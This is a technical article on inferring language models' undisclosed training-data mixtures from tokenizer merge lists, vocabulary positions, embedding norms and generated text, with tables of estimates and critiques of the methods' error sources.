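Tokenizers are much easier to experiment on than language models. Hayase (2026) points out in *On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems* that the training algorithm is known, gives the same result every time, and needs little compute and no specialised chips. Hayase and colleagues could therefore train 100 tokenizers for each setting they tested, each on 10 GB of text with randomly chosen shares of each category. The categories came from 112 natural languages, 37 programming languages, or five domains (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code). The researchers counted pairs in up to 1 GB of reference text per category, drawn from the same sources as the training text.

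They compared the linear program with two simpler methods. The first uses encoding efficiency: a tokenizer that packs more bytes of Thai into each token, compared with a tokenizer trained only on Thai, probably saw more Thai. The second assigns each token in the vocabulary to the category where it is most frequent, then counts the tokens in each category. These are the results for mixtures of five categories:

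| Method | Natural languages | Programming languages | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | −1.39 (20 points) | −1.39 (20 points) | −1.39 (20 points) |
| Encoding efficiency | −2.02 (10 points) | −2.54 (5 points) | −1.69 (14 points) |
| Token classification | −2.12 (9 points) | −1.92 (11 points) | −1.64 (15 points) |
| Linear program | −7.30 (0.02 points) | −6.46 (0.06 points) | −3.74 (1.3 points) |

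The first number in each cell is the average base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, so a decrease of 1 means a tenfold smaller squared error. The number in brackets is the corresponding typical error in percentage points. For domains, the mean squared error is $10^{-3.74} \approx 0.00018$, and its square root is 0.013, or 1.3 points.

The method stays accurate with more categories. With all 112 languages, the linear program scored −7.69, against −4.46 for the better of the two simple methods. Domain shares are harder to estimate because an English book and an English Wikipedia article use mostly the same words at only slightly different frequencies.

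These scores overstate how well the method would work on commercial tokenizers, because the reference text came from the same sources as the training text. Hayase and colleagues also trained tokenizers on web text in ten languages and counted pairs in Wikipedia articles in those languages. The score worsened from −7.66 to −3.53, and the typical error rose from 0.015 percentage points to 1.7. This is still better than either simple method managed with matching text. An error of that size would make an estimate of 1% Welsh useless, though an estimate of 30% French would still be useful. An outsider can't fix the problem by collecting more mismatched text, because beyond a certain amount, extra Wikipedia text made the estimates worse.

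Wikipedia is an unusually poor substitute for the web, so the error may be smaller with well-chosen reference text. But the effect of mismatched text was tested only on languages. Telling books from web pages is hard even with matching text, and nobody knows how much harder it is with mismatched text.

In another test, the program's list of categories omitted between 1 and 50 of the 112 languages, though the tokenizer's training text contained them. The errors on the remaining languages grew with the amount of omitted text but stayed well below those of random guessing. Because the estimated shares must add up to 100%, the program assigns the omitted text to other categories, so their combined share is too high. The same would happen today with model-written text, which had no category of its own in the 2024 analysis.

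### The 2024 estimates for commercial tokenizers

Hayase and colleagues applied the method to ten published tokenizers, using 116 categories: 111 languages other than English, four kinds of English text, and code. The table gives seven of the results as percentages of bytes. Academic text and Wikipedia make up most of what each row omits.

| Tokenizer | Non-English text | Code | English web pages | English books |
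|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 83.6 | 15.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.2 | 62.6 | 27.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 39.0 | 32.8 | 20.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 (added merges only) | 48.5 | 30.2 | 12.7 | 8.5 |
| Mistral NeMo | 46.6 | 18.3 | 17.1 | 9.6 |
| Gemma | 28.4 | 25.9 | 25.6 | 12.8 |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 3.7 | 57.5 | 12.7 | 17.4 |

These estimates cover the text that developers trained their tokenizers on in 2024 or earlier, and they shouldn't be used to describe today's models. As Hayase notes, they are often the only public information about that text.

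The results agree with what developers have disclosed about languages. OpenAI filtered GPT-2's training data to keep only English, and the estimate is 99.1% English. Mistral named English, French, Italian, German and Spanish as the languages its early models handle, and those are the five largest languages in the estimate for its first tokenizer. But these checks only confirm which languages were present. The closest thing to a check on the shares comes from GPT-NeoX, whose developers trained its tokenizer on the Pile, a public dataset, after increasing the weight of some parts. Hayase and colleagues call their estimate "generally consistent" with that data, but their categories don't match the Pile's, so the comparison is loose.

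The large differences in the table are safe to rely on. Non-English text rose from 3% of the GPT-3.5 tokenizer's training data to 39% of GPT-4o's, and an error of a few points wouldn't change the conclusion that it rose sharply. The high code share in the early Claude tokenizer's data is similarly hard to attribute to error. Small differences are less reliable, and the estimates for French (2.9%) and Russian (2.8%) are too close to show which was more common in the GPT-4o tokenizer's data.

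### Where the estimates go wrong

Most of the serious errors come from assuming that the tokenizer and the model were trained on the same text. Developers often keep a tokenizer for years. Meister (2026) writes in *TokEval* that they typically choose one by a few simple criteria, such as vocabulary size and compression, and rarely revisit the choice. OpenAI reused GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5's for GPT-4, and Meta reused the first Llama tokenizer for Llama 2. *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, an unofficial software library, lists one tokenizer, o200k_base, for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, the o1, o3 and o4 models and the GPT-5 series.

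Estimating the code share of all those models from the tokenizer would give 32.8% every time, however much OpenAI changed the training mixture in between, so the estimates can't be used to compare the models. When a developer reuses a tokenizer, the estimate is too low for any kind of text whose share has since increased and too high for any whose share has fallen.

Extended tokenizers can produce even larger errors. Meta built Llama 3's merge list by copying the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's tokenizer and adding 27,744 of its own. The analysis of commercial tokenizers normally uses the first 30,000 merges, which here are all OpenAI's. Someone who didn't notice would conclude that Meta's text was 63% code and 3% non-English. Hayase and colleagues avoided this by using only the added merges, but their estimate of 48.5% non-English text is still far above the 7% to 16% calculated earlier for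 Llama 3.1's training mixture from Meta's own figures. Meta seems to have chosen the extra text mainly to make up for the weakness of OpenAI's tokenizer in languages other than English. Comparing a new merge list with older ones takes minutes and should come before any estimate.

Other extensions leave no trace in the merge list. According to *Task-Centric Acceleration of Small-Language Models* (2026), Hugging Face's software stores tokens added to an existing tokenizer separately and records no merges for them. If a company adapted an open model to Thai this way, the Thai share estimated from the merge list would not change.

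Even a new tokenizer may be trained on text that the developer deliberately balanced. A developer who wants to serve speakers of small languages has a reason to give those languages more weight in the tokenizer's text than in the model's, since their text would otherwise break into many short tokens and cost more to process. The estimates would then be too high for small languages and too low for English as measures of the model's training data. GPT-4o's estimates fit this pattern. Georgian and Chinese are both at 0.8%, although the web corpus that Hayase and colleagues used for reference contains over 90 times as much Chinese as Georgian.

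Balancing may not be the whole explanation, because Chinese looks suspiciously low in other tokenizers too. Its estimated share is 0.3% of the text behind Llama 3's added merges, 0.2% for Mistral NeMo and 0.1% for Gemma, where even Welsh has 0.4%. It would be strange if four companies had all given Chinese so little weight.

Part of the reason may be the number of Chinese characters. Gemma, the first Llama and the first Mistral model use tokenizers that start from characters instead of bytes. On 100 test tokenizers of this kind, the score for mixtures of ten languages was −4.09 (an error of 0.9 points), compared with −7.65 for tokenizers that start from bytes. Hayase and colleagues think this is because a language with thousands of characters spreads its text over a very large number of pairs, each fairly rare, so its merges come late in the list, after the part the program uses. This doesn't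 explain the low figures for GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral NeMo, whose tokenizers start from bytes, though a milder version of the problem might combine with mismatched reference text to lower them.

The book shares are also hard to believe. All ten tokenizers' training data is estimated to be between 7% and 26% books. The estimate for GPT-2 is 15.4%, yet OpenAI's dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI did find some books in it, and Hayase and colleagues suggest that there may have been more than OpenAI realised. They also suggest that developers might favour books when training tokenizers because books use a more standard vocabulary, which could explain the gap between the estimate for Llama 1's tokenizer and Meta's published mixture.

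A simpler explanation is that the reference web text was lower in quality than the developer's. The program can only model the tokenizer's training text as a mix of its reference categories. If the developer kept only well-edited web pages and the reference sample is full of product listings and spam, a mix of web pages and books may fit the merge order better than web pages alone, and the program would then overestimate the share of books and underestimate the share of web text. Nobody seems to have tested this, although it would be easy to train a tokenizer on filtered web text without any books and check the program's estimates. Until then, it is safer to add the English categories together and rely only on the total.

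### When the merge order is missing

The method fails completely if the developer withholds the merge order, but a published vocabulary usually reveals it. Tokenizers normally number their tokens in the order of creation, and Hayase and colleagues show that anyone can rebuild the merges from a vocabulary in that order. OpenAI's tiktoken library stores a rank for each token, which is enough to rebuild them (documented in Jain, 2026, *tiktoken 0.14.0*).

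A developer could shuffle the merges after training, but this damages the model. *Train It and Forget It* (Sawada and Goyal, 2025) tested this on Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell only from 65.6% to 61.7%, but a measure of how closely its open-ended writing resembled human text fell from 0.90 to 0.25.

Sawada and Goyal had much better results when they ignored the merge list and split each word by taking the longest token that matched its start, then doing the same for the rest. This had little effect on performance and requires no retraining, so a developer could switch to this method and publish an unordered vocabulary. Sawada and Goyal present this as a way to protect training data, but it only works if the developer also renumbers the tokens, because the merge order can otherwise be read from their numbers.

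An outsider can still apply the token classification method to an unordered vocabulary, with a typical error of 9 percentage points on five languages in the controlled tests. If the tokenizer is closed but the developer offers a token counter, as Anthropic does, an outsider can estimate shares from encoding efficiency, with an error of about 10 points. Either method could show that a tokenizer was trained on a lot of Japanese, but the errors are too large to distinguish a 5% share from a 10% share.

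Obscuring the merge order does not fully hide the tokenizer's training data. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) tested whether a particular dataset was in that data and found that the evidence comes from rare tokens. Their test still had an AUC of about 0.71 after they randomized the merge order.

### Which current models have a usable tokenizer

| Models | Public tokenizer with merge order | What an estimate would describe |
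|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 series | Yes, the same one as GPT-4o | Text that OpenAI chose by 2024 |
| GPT-6 family | Not confirmed | Unknown |
| Claude 3 and later | No | Nothing, except through token counts |
| Gemini | Only Gemma's, which may be part of Gemini's | Text from 2024 or earlier, if the two still match |
| Llama 3, DeepSeek V3, Qwen2, Mistral | Yes | That tokenizer's text, after checking for copied merges |

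The public record doesn't make clear which tokenizer GPT-6 uses. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes the models in detail without naming one. The examples in version 0.14.0 of OpenAI's tokenizer library, released on 17 August 2026, still use GPT-4o and o200k_base. An outsider could test whether GPT-6 uses o200k_base too by sending it short texts in many languages and comparing the number of tokens OpenAI bills for with the number o200k_base produces. If the numbers matched for every text, the tokenizer would almost certainly be the same, and the 2024 estimate would then be as out of date for GPT-6 as it is for GPT-5.

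The 57.5% code estimate for Claude applies only to the early public tokenizer, which Anthropic stopped using for new models in 2024. Gemma's tokenizer is a subset of Gemini's, and Hayase and colleagues thought it likely that Google had cut off the end of Gemini's longer merge list. If so, the Gemma estimate also applied to the Gemini models of the time, but not necessarily to later ones.

Open-weight models are the best remaining targets because nobody can run them without the tokenizer. *tiktoken 3.5.0*, another unofficial library, collects the vocabularies of Llama 3, DeepSeek V3, Qwen2 and Mistral. The 2024 analysis did not cover DeepSeek or Qwen, so anyone with a few processors could produce new estimates for them in a day.

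This method will work only as long as developers use ordinary byte-pair encoding. Meister lists several newer variants, including SuperBPE, which lets tokens extend across spaces later in the tokenizer's training. An outsider would have to change how they count pairs to follow the new rules. UnigramLM, an older alternative, starts with a large vocabulary and removes tokens from it, so it produces no merge list to analyse.

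## Finding traces of particular text in vocabularies and weights

A published tokenizer also contains evidence about individual words and phrases. GPT-4o's vocabulary has a single token for a Chinese phrase meaning "win the lottery every day", and byte-pair encoding creates tokens only for strings that occur often in its training text. It is tempting to conclude that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a lot of gambling spam. But this conclusion mixes up three claims that need different evidence:

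| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The string was common in the tokenizer's training text | The string has its own token, and the token's position in the vocabulary | Whether the model trained on the same text |
| Text of this kind made up a given share of the corpus | The token's estimated frequency, plus an assumption about how often such text contains the string | Whether the assumption holds for the developer's text |
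| The model saw the string in training | The token's weights, and whether the model can translate or repeat it | How often the model saw it, and on what kind of page |

### Position and frequency

Because the tokenizer merges the most frequent pair first, tokens with low numbers tend to be common and tokens with high numbers rare. On logarithmic scales the relation is close to a straight line. If $f_i$ is the frequency of token number $i$, then

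$$\log f_i \approx c - \alpha \log i$$

This resembles Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* reports a slope $\alpha$ of 1.46 for a 200,000-token vocabulary trained on web text, excluding roughly the first 9,800 tokens. At that slope, token 20,000 is about ten times as frequent as token 100,000, since $5^{1.46} \approx 10$.

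Individual tokens can be far from the line. For example, the fragment " TheNitrome" was common enough to enter GPT-2's vocabulary, but it hardly ever occurs alone because the tokenizer merges it into the longer username " TheNitromeFan". A string can also be frequent without being widespread. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched the public tokenizer data of StarCoder2, an open code model, for the origin of its strangest tokens and found that several Swiss German words came from one file of solutions to a Wordle game.

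### Testing for a whole dataset

Rare strings like these can reveal whether a particular dataset was in the tokenizer's text. The tokenizer study mentioned above tried five tests on 1.7 million web pages from 4,133 websites, using a random half of the websites to train each target tokenizer. The most accurate test has three steps:

1. Train 96 tokenizers on random samples of web text, some with the website in question and some without it.
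2. Discard every token that turns up in both groups.
3. See which group's remaining tokens overlap more with the target's vocabulary.

The AUC fell from 0.771 with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens to 0.693 with one of 80,000, probably because a larger vocabulary has room for more rare strings. At a 1% false alarm rate, the test found 35% of the websites that were in the training text. It did better on large websites, with an AUC of 0.882 for those with 800 to 1,200 pages. Comparing the whole merge order was no better than guessing, since a single website barely changes the order of common tokens.

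Another test takes less compute because it needs only one extra tokenizer. It looks for a token that occurs mostly on the website in question and whose position in the vocabulary suggests that it is rare overall. The test's AUC was 0.740.

Both tests assume that the outsider can sample text similar to the developer's. They would probably do worse on a commercial tokenizer, because the training text in the experiment came from only about 2,000 websites. A developer can also weaken them by deleting rare tokens. Removing tokens that occurred fewer than 64 times lowered the best AUC from 0.771 to 0.717.

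### Polluted Chinese tokens

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and kept for GPT-5. A team of native speakers labelled more than 3,500 Chinese tokens by hand, searching Google when a meaning wasn't obvious, as with "green grass", the name of a pornographic app. The researchers then used the labels to fine-tune a Chinese language model to classify tokens in other vocabularies. The model receives a token with its top ten search results and assigns it to a category such as adult content, online gambling or normal text.

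According to the abstract, more than 23% of OpenAI's long Chinese tokens (those with more than two characters) concern pornography or gambling. The detailed results give 13.2% for pornography and 27.7% for gambling, or 41% together, and the paper does not explain why this total differs from the abstract's. Both totals are far higher than those for other vocabularies, such as 0.3% for Alibaba's Qwen models and zero for OpenAI's own GPT-4. The real gap may be even larger, because the detector also flagged ordinary phrases in other vocabularies, including "sexual disease" in DeepSeek's.

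So spam was almost certainly common in the Chinese part of the tokenizer's text. It is much harder to work out how common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried this for web pages that mention a certain Japanese adult film actress, whose name is token 185,946. From that position they estimated that her name made up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. They then divided by the name's share of the text on Common Crawl pages that mention her, which works out at about 0.017%:

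$$\frac{0.000085\%}{0.017\%} = 0.5\%$$

To check the result, they mixed such pages into the Pile at a 0.5% share and trained a new tokenizer. The name became token 181,497, close to its real position. Noticeably higher or lower shares gave a worse match.

The estimate still depends on several assumptions, including that OpenAI's text has the same relation between position and frequency as public datasets. The method passed a rough test of this on mC4, a public multilingual web dataset, where it estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, compared with a true figure of 2.14%. It did worse on Dolma, an open English dataset to which the researchers had added some Chinese pages. The ranges fitted on other datasets contained the true frequency of only 60% to 69% of the polluted tokens.

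Another assumption is that pages in OpenAI's data mention the actress as often as pages in Common Crawl do. If OpenAI's pages mentioned her twice as often, the estimate would fall to 0.25%. The retraining check cannot detect such an error because it uses the same Common Crawl pages.

It is also unclear what the 0.5% is a share of. The paper describes it in one place as a share of the Chinese data and in another as a share of the training data. Hayase and colleagues estimate that Chinese makes up 0.8% of this tokenizer's text, so 0.5% of the Chinese part would be 0.004% of the whole. The retraining check added the pages to a mostly English dataset, which fits the second reading better. Because the two readings differ by a factor of 125, the estimate shouldn't go into a dataset of training mixtures.

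In the paper's most striking comparison, Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". Nearly all of that ratio seems to come from token length, because their formula multiplies frequency by length in bytes, and the name has five characters to the greeting's two. The two tokens are only 2,687 places apart in the vocabulary, which corresponds to a difference in frequency of a few per cent.

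### Estimating the frequency of any token

In August 2026 a team with the same lead author extended the method to tokens of every kind. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, replace the single line with several:

1. Train a tokenizer on a known corpus and plot each token's position against its share of the text, both on logarithmic scales.
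2. Fit up to 14 straight lines through the cloud of points at different heights. One line might have half of the points below it and another 90%.
3. For a token in the target vocabulary, read off the share that each line predicts at that position.
4. Average the logarithms of these predictions, giving more weight to those with many known points nearby.

If line $\tau$ has intercept $a_\tau$ and slope $b_\tau$, the estimate for token $i$ is

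$$\log \hat f_i = \sum_\tau w_{i,\tau}\,(a_\tau + b_\tau \log i)$$

where the weights $w_{i,\tau}$ add up to 1. The reported errors are as low as 3%, but they grow quickly when the known corpus is unlike the target:

| Target text | Known corpus | Lines | Reported error | Possible error for a token with a share of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four languages, equal shares | The same four languages | 11 | 3.0% | A factor of 1.5 |
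| Web, books, code and mathematics, equal shares | Web, Wikipedia, code and mathematics | 14 | 4.5% | A factor of 1.9 |
| The same | Code only | 14 | 9.3% | A factor of 3.6 |
| The same | Code only | 3 | 31.4% | A factor of 77 |

The last column is there because the errors are probably in the logarithm of the share, not the share itself. An appendix describes one set of results this way, and it is hard to see how the others could be ordinary percentages, because the estimate depends only on a token's position and tokens at similar positions can differ widely in frequency. The natural logarithm of a one-in-a-million share is −13.8. A 3% error in that number is 0.41, which puts the share off by a factor of $e^{0.41} \approx 1.5$. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common string from a rare one, but not to detect a 20% difference between two strings.

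Zhang, Ren and colleagues also added up the token estimates to get shares for whole languages and domains. They report errors of about 3% for languages and 5% for domains, compared with 9% and 15% for the linear program described in the previous section. However, the true shares in these tests were all equal, so guessing 25% for every category would have scored perfectly. A better test is SmolLM, a small open model whose data was 87% educational web pages, 11% synthetic text and 2% Python code. The error there was about 6%, compared with 9% for the linear program.

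### Under-trained tokens

Evidence from the tokenizer does not show that the model itself was trained on a string. A string can be common enough in the tokenizer's training text to get its own token but hardly appear in the model's training data. Researchers call such tokens under-trained or "glitch" tokens. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username in GPT-2's vocabulary. When a prompt contains such a token, the model may be unable to repeat it or may produce nonsense.

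With access to the weights, an outsider can look for these tokens directly. A model stores each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the norm is the length of that list treated as a vector. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. If a token never occurs in the input, nothing counteracts the shrinking. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, its norm after $n$ steps is

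$$\|e_n\| = (1-\eta\lambda)^n\,\|e_0\|$$

and it approaches zero. Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and their unseen tokens keep changing because the model learns never to predict them. For these models, Land and Bartolo measure how closely a token's embedding points in the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused.

They tested these measures on a version of OLMo whose true token counts they had, and found that the measures correlated strongly with the counts, from the rarest tokens to the most common. They also prompted the model to repeat tokens, and counted a token as failed if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. Of all the tokens tested, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 2% ranked as most suspicious based on the weights.

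The number of under-trained tokens can also indicate how far a model's training data differs from its tokenizer's. Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 such tokens in GPT-NeoX and 14 in Pythia, both trained on the same dataset as the GPT-NeoX tokenizer they use. They confirmed 178 in OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data. An outsider could count under-trained tokens before using a merge list as evidence about a model's data mixture.

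Norms are less informative if the developer doesn't apply weight decay to embeddings, as with the first OLMo model. Testing only whether a model mishandles a token is a poor substitute for using norms. *GlitchPatch* (2026) classifies 12% to 20% of the vocabulary as glitch tokens in several open models, while Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1% to 1%. Its rates for two sizes of Llama 3.1 with the same vocabulary are 17% and 12%, which suggests that the rate depends partly on the model's ability.

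A model's weights may also show which text was unusually common in its training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) finds clusters of objectionable words in the dominant patterns of a small Qwen model's output weights and attributes them to over-representation in the training data. This explanation is plausible, but Qwen's data is not public, so nobody outside Alibaba can compare the clusters with actual word counts.

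### What gpt-oss suggests about GPT-5

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly explained 44% of OpenAI's polluted Chinese tokens, compared with 88% of normal Chinese tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary splits the same phrases into shorter tokens, explained 72% of them. When the newer models failed, they often produced other spam phrases, which suggests that they had seen such phrases together in training.

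In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with almost the same vocabulary as GPT-5. That September an independent analyst used the released weights to measure the norm of every token's embedding. About 936 tokens had norms close to 2. Nearly all were reserved tokens or bytes that valid text rarely or never contains, so they probably never occurred in training. The Chinese spam phrases were not in this group, and many had norms of around 200, among the highest of any non-English tokens.

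The analyst then took about 50 of the Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked three versions of GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models to translate each one and name its language. Each model was asked four times per token. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, the full GPT-5 model got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, always answered correctly, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate.

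The successes are good evidence that those strings were in GPT-5's training data. A model receives a token as a single unit, without the characters inside it, so it has to learn the token's meaning from text that contains it. The failures are weaker evidence that a string was absent, because a model may not learn what a string means from only a few occurrences.

The analyst concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. The phrases may well have originated there, but OpenAI could have collected them from GitHub, the code-sharing site, where some repositories are full of spam and others list phrases for moderators to block. Tokens with more search results on GitHub tended to get more correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.45), but phrases that are common on GitHub are probably common elsewhere too.

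Other conclusions from the norms are guesses. The English tokens with the highest norms include " code", " accordingly" and "Moreover", so the analyst suggested that training might have ended with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. It is equally possible that words used in reasoning receive larger updates. There is also no good explanation for the high norms of the spam phrases, some of which no version of the model could translate. Without one, a high norm in gpt-oss can't be taken as a sign that a string was common in its training data.

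## Estimating the mixture from text the model generates

Text that a model generates is more direct evidence about its training than its tokenizer, which reflects text that the developer collected, sometimes years before training the model. A special start token usually marks where each training document begins. Given only that token, a base model generates the opening of a document much like those in its training data. Over many such openings, the fraction in French should be close to the fraction of training documents in French, if the model has learned its training text well.

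### Counting languages

Takase and Honda use the simplest version of this idea to count languages. They sample their 100,000 sequences from the model's unaltered probabilities and identify each one's language with fastText, a free language classifier.

These are some of their estimates, with a sample of Common Crawl for comparison. Each estimate comes from one small model in the family, with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters.

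| Source of text | English | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.7% | 16.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| LLM-jp-3 | 63.4% | 0.1% | 36.4% | 0.0% |

The Llama 3.1 estimate leaves 7.7% for languages other than English, within the 7% to 16% interval calculated earlier from Meta's own categories. This is encouraging but not a strict test, because the interval is wide and fastText has no category for code. The 17% of Llama 3.1's training data that was code therefore had to be counted as natural language.

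The rank correlations with Meta's published shares for Llama 2 are Kendall coefficients. A Kendall coefficient is the fraction of language pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. The values mean that roughly nine pairs in ten were in the right order for the base models (0.77 and 0.80) and about eight in ten for the fine-tuned versions (0.62 and 0.60).

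Those coefficients reveal very little about the shares. In Meta's list, which *MEXA* (2024) reproduces, English has 89.7% and an "unknown" category that includes code has 8.4%. About two dozen other languages make up the remaining 2%, so in nearly every pair of languages, both shares are tiny. For example, Ukrainian has 0.07% and Korean 0.06%, which would be 70 and 60 sequences out of 100,000. Each of those counts would vary by about eight from one run to the next, so which language in such a pair ranks higher is partly luck.

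This may be why two more runs of the larger Llama 2 base model, with different random seeds, gave only 0.70 and 0.71. Changing the seed lowered the coefficient by about 0.1, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for fine-tuning, so these numbers don't show how much harm fine-tuning does, though there are better reasons to avoid fine-tuned models.

Takase and Honda don't report the English share they estimated for Llama 2, and their table of estimates repeats Meta's figures for that model. Their estimates for the other languages aren't fully independent of Meta's figures either, because both used fastText. Meta ran it on whole documents and labeled a document "unknown" if the classifier's confidence was below 0.5, as *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) describes. If fastText regularly mistakes one language for another, the error affects both sets of figures and makes them agree more than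 they should.

The estimated shares can be checked directly for one model in the table. LLM-jp's *llm jp 3 1.8b*, the model card from a Japanese research project, lists training tokens by dataset. The totals are 1,007 billion tokens of Japanese, about 950 billion of English and 114 billion of code, so Japanese makes up 49%. Takase and Honda estimate 36.4%. Even if fastText counted all the code as English, the English share should be about 51%, but they estimate 63.4%. This 12-point error makes English look like the main language, although the corpus contains more Japanese. The rank correlation for this model, measured against a sample of its corpus, was still 0.61, which Takase and Honda describe as strong.

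Part of this error may come from sampling by document rather than by token. The start token makes the model begin a document, so a 300-page report is no more likely to appear than a short web page. LLM-jp's Japanese text includes 237 billion tokens from PDFs, which tend to be long. Without them, Japanese would be 42% of the tokens. Takase and Honda let the model continue past the end of a short document into another one, which helps a little, but they cut every sequence off at 1,000 tokens. Their counts therefore fall between shares of documents and shares of tokens.

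### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

The same procedure works for domains if a classifier can tell them apart, which is harder than telling languages apart. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, tried it on MAP-NEO 7B, a model whose training corpus is public. They generated 100,000 texts and sorted them with a classifier that was over 90% accurate. The estimated shares of Common Crawl and code were about right, but those of the smaller categories were not. Some of the error comes from the generated text. The sample they print is a jumble of image tags, forum markup and Reddit links that would be hard to put in any category.

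*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) had more success with two small models trained on SlimPajama, a public dataset with seven labelled sources. A classifier assigned 2,048 generated sequences per model to sources, and the resulting shares were close to the true ones for most sources. One of the models was trained on only four of the seven sources. The classifier correctly assigned almost none of that model's text to arXiv or Stack Exchange, two of the missing sources, but it did assign some Common Crawl text to C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl.

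*LLMSurgeon*, the method that Luo and colleagues developed, tries to undo this kind of mistake:

1. Train a classifier on reference documents from each domain. Luo and colleagues use 5,000 per domain and DistilBERT, a small language model.
2. Run the classifier on further reference documents and record the average probability $C_{ij}$ that it gives to domain $j$ when the text is really from domain $i$. The table of these numbers is the confusion matrix $C$.
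3. Have the target model generate text from neutral prompts, and average the classifier's probabilities over all of it. The result is a list of observed shares, $\bar p$.
4. Find the mixture $\pi$ that would have produced those observed shares.

If the generated text has the mixture $\pi$, the classifier's average probability for domain $j$ should be $\sum_i \pi_i C_{ij}$. In matrix form, this makes $C^\top \pi$ equal to $\bar p$. Because of sampling error the two may not match exactly, so Luo and colleagues choose the closest fit among valid mixtures:

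$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \lVert C^\top \pi - \bar p \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i \pi_i = 1$$

This estimate depends on the label-shift assumption, which is that the generated text and the reference text differ only in how much of each kind of text they contain. The code the model generates has to look like the reference code, its encyclopedia articles like the reference articles, and so on, so that the classifier makes the same mistakes at the same rates on both.

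The best evidence for the assumption comes from another experiment in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, which used three models, each trained on a different web dataset. A classifier trained only on the original datasets identified the source of 89.2% of the generated texts, compared with 89.8% of real ones. However, that classifier was trained on the same datasets as the models, whereas Luo and colleagues often have to use reference text from a different collection, as any outsider would with an undisclosed mixture.

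Even if the assumption holds, the result is the mixture of the generated text, not of the training text. Liang and colleagues proposed a formula for inferring the training mixture from the generated one, based on "data mixing laws", which relate a model's loss on a domain to the domains' shares of the training data. Their derivation treats the probability that the model generates text in a domain as the average probability of the texts in that domain, when it should be the sum of their probabilities, so the formula doesn't follow. They didn't use it in their experiment because nobody has measured the constants it needs for a large language model.

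### A worked example

Suppose that there are only two domains, web and code, and that the classifier labels web text as web 90% of the time and code as web 20% of the time. If web text makes up a share $a$ of what the model generates, the classifier should label this much of it as web:

$$0.9a + 0.2(1-a) = 0.2 + 0.7a$$

If the observed share is 76%, then $a = 0.56/0.7 = 0.8$, so the corrected estimate is 80% web, four percentage points above the uncorrected count. A one-point error in the observed share would change the corrected estimate by about 1.4 points, which is tolerable.

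Now suppose the classifier can barely tell the domains apart, and labels web text as web 55% of the time and code as web 45% of the time. The expected share labeled web is $0.45 + 0.1a$, so a true web share of 80% should produce an observed share of 53%. If the observed share is 54% instead, the estimate becomes 90%, so a one-point error in the observed share causes a ten-point error in the estimate.

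Errors of that size are easy to make. The example run in Luo and colleagues' published code uses 300 prompts. With 300 texts and one label for each, random variation in the observed share would be nearly three points, which the correction would magnify to about 29 points. A small failure of the label-shift assumption can cause a similar error. If the classifier labelled the model's own code as web 55% of the time, rather than the 45% measured on the reference code, the observed share would be 55% and the estimate would be 100% web.

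The software also plots $\bar p$ against $C^\top\hat\pi$ to show how well the solution fits. A poor fit is a clear warning, but a good fit is little evidence that the assumption is true. With the first classifier, any observed share between 20% and 90% fits some mixture perfectly, whether or not the assumption holds. The same is true with more domains, because there are as many unknown shares as observed ones. As long as the classifier can tell the domains apart at all, the fit is imperfect only when an exact solution would need a negative share.

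### Accuracy with 6, 17 and 87 domains

Luo and colleagues tested the method on open models with documented mixtures:

| Domains | Models | Overlap accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (web, GitHub, Wikipedia, books, arXiv, Stack Exchange) | OLMo-1B, LLaMA-1 7B and 65B | 94% to 95% |
| The same 6 | Amber | 79% |
| 17 parts of the Pile | GPT-Neo, Pythia 2.8B and 12B | 62% to 66% |
| 87 programming languages | StarCoder | 30% |

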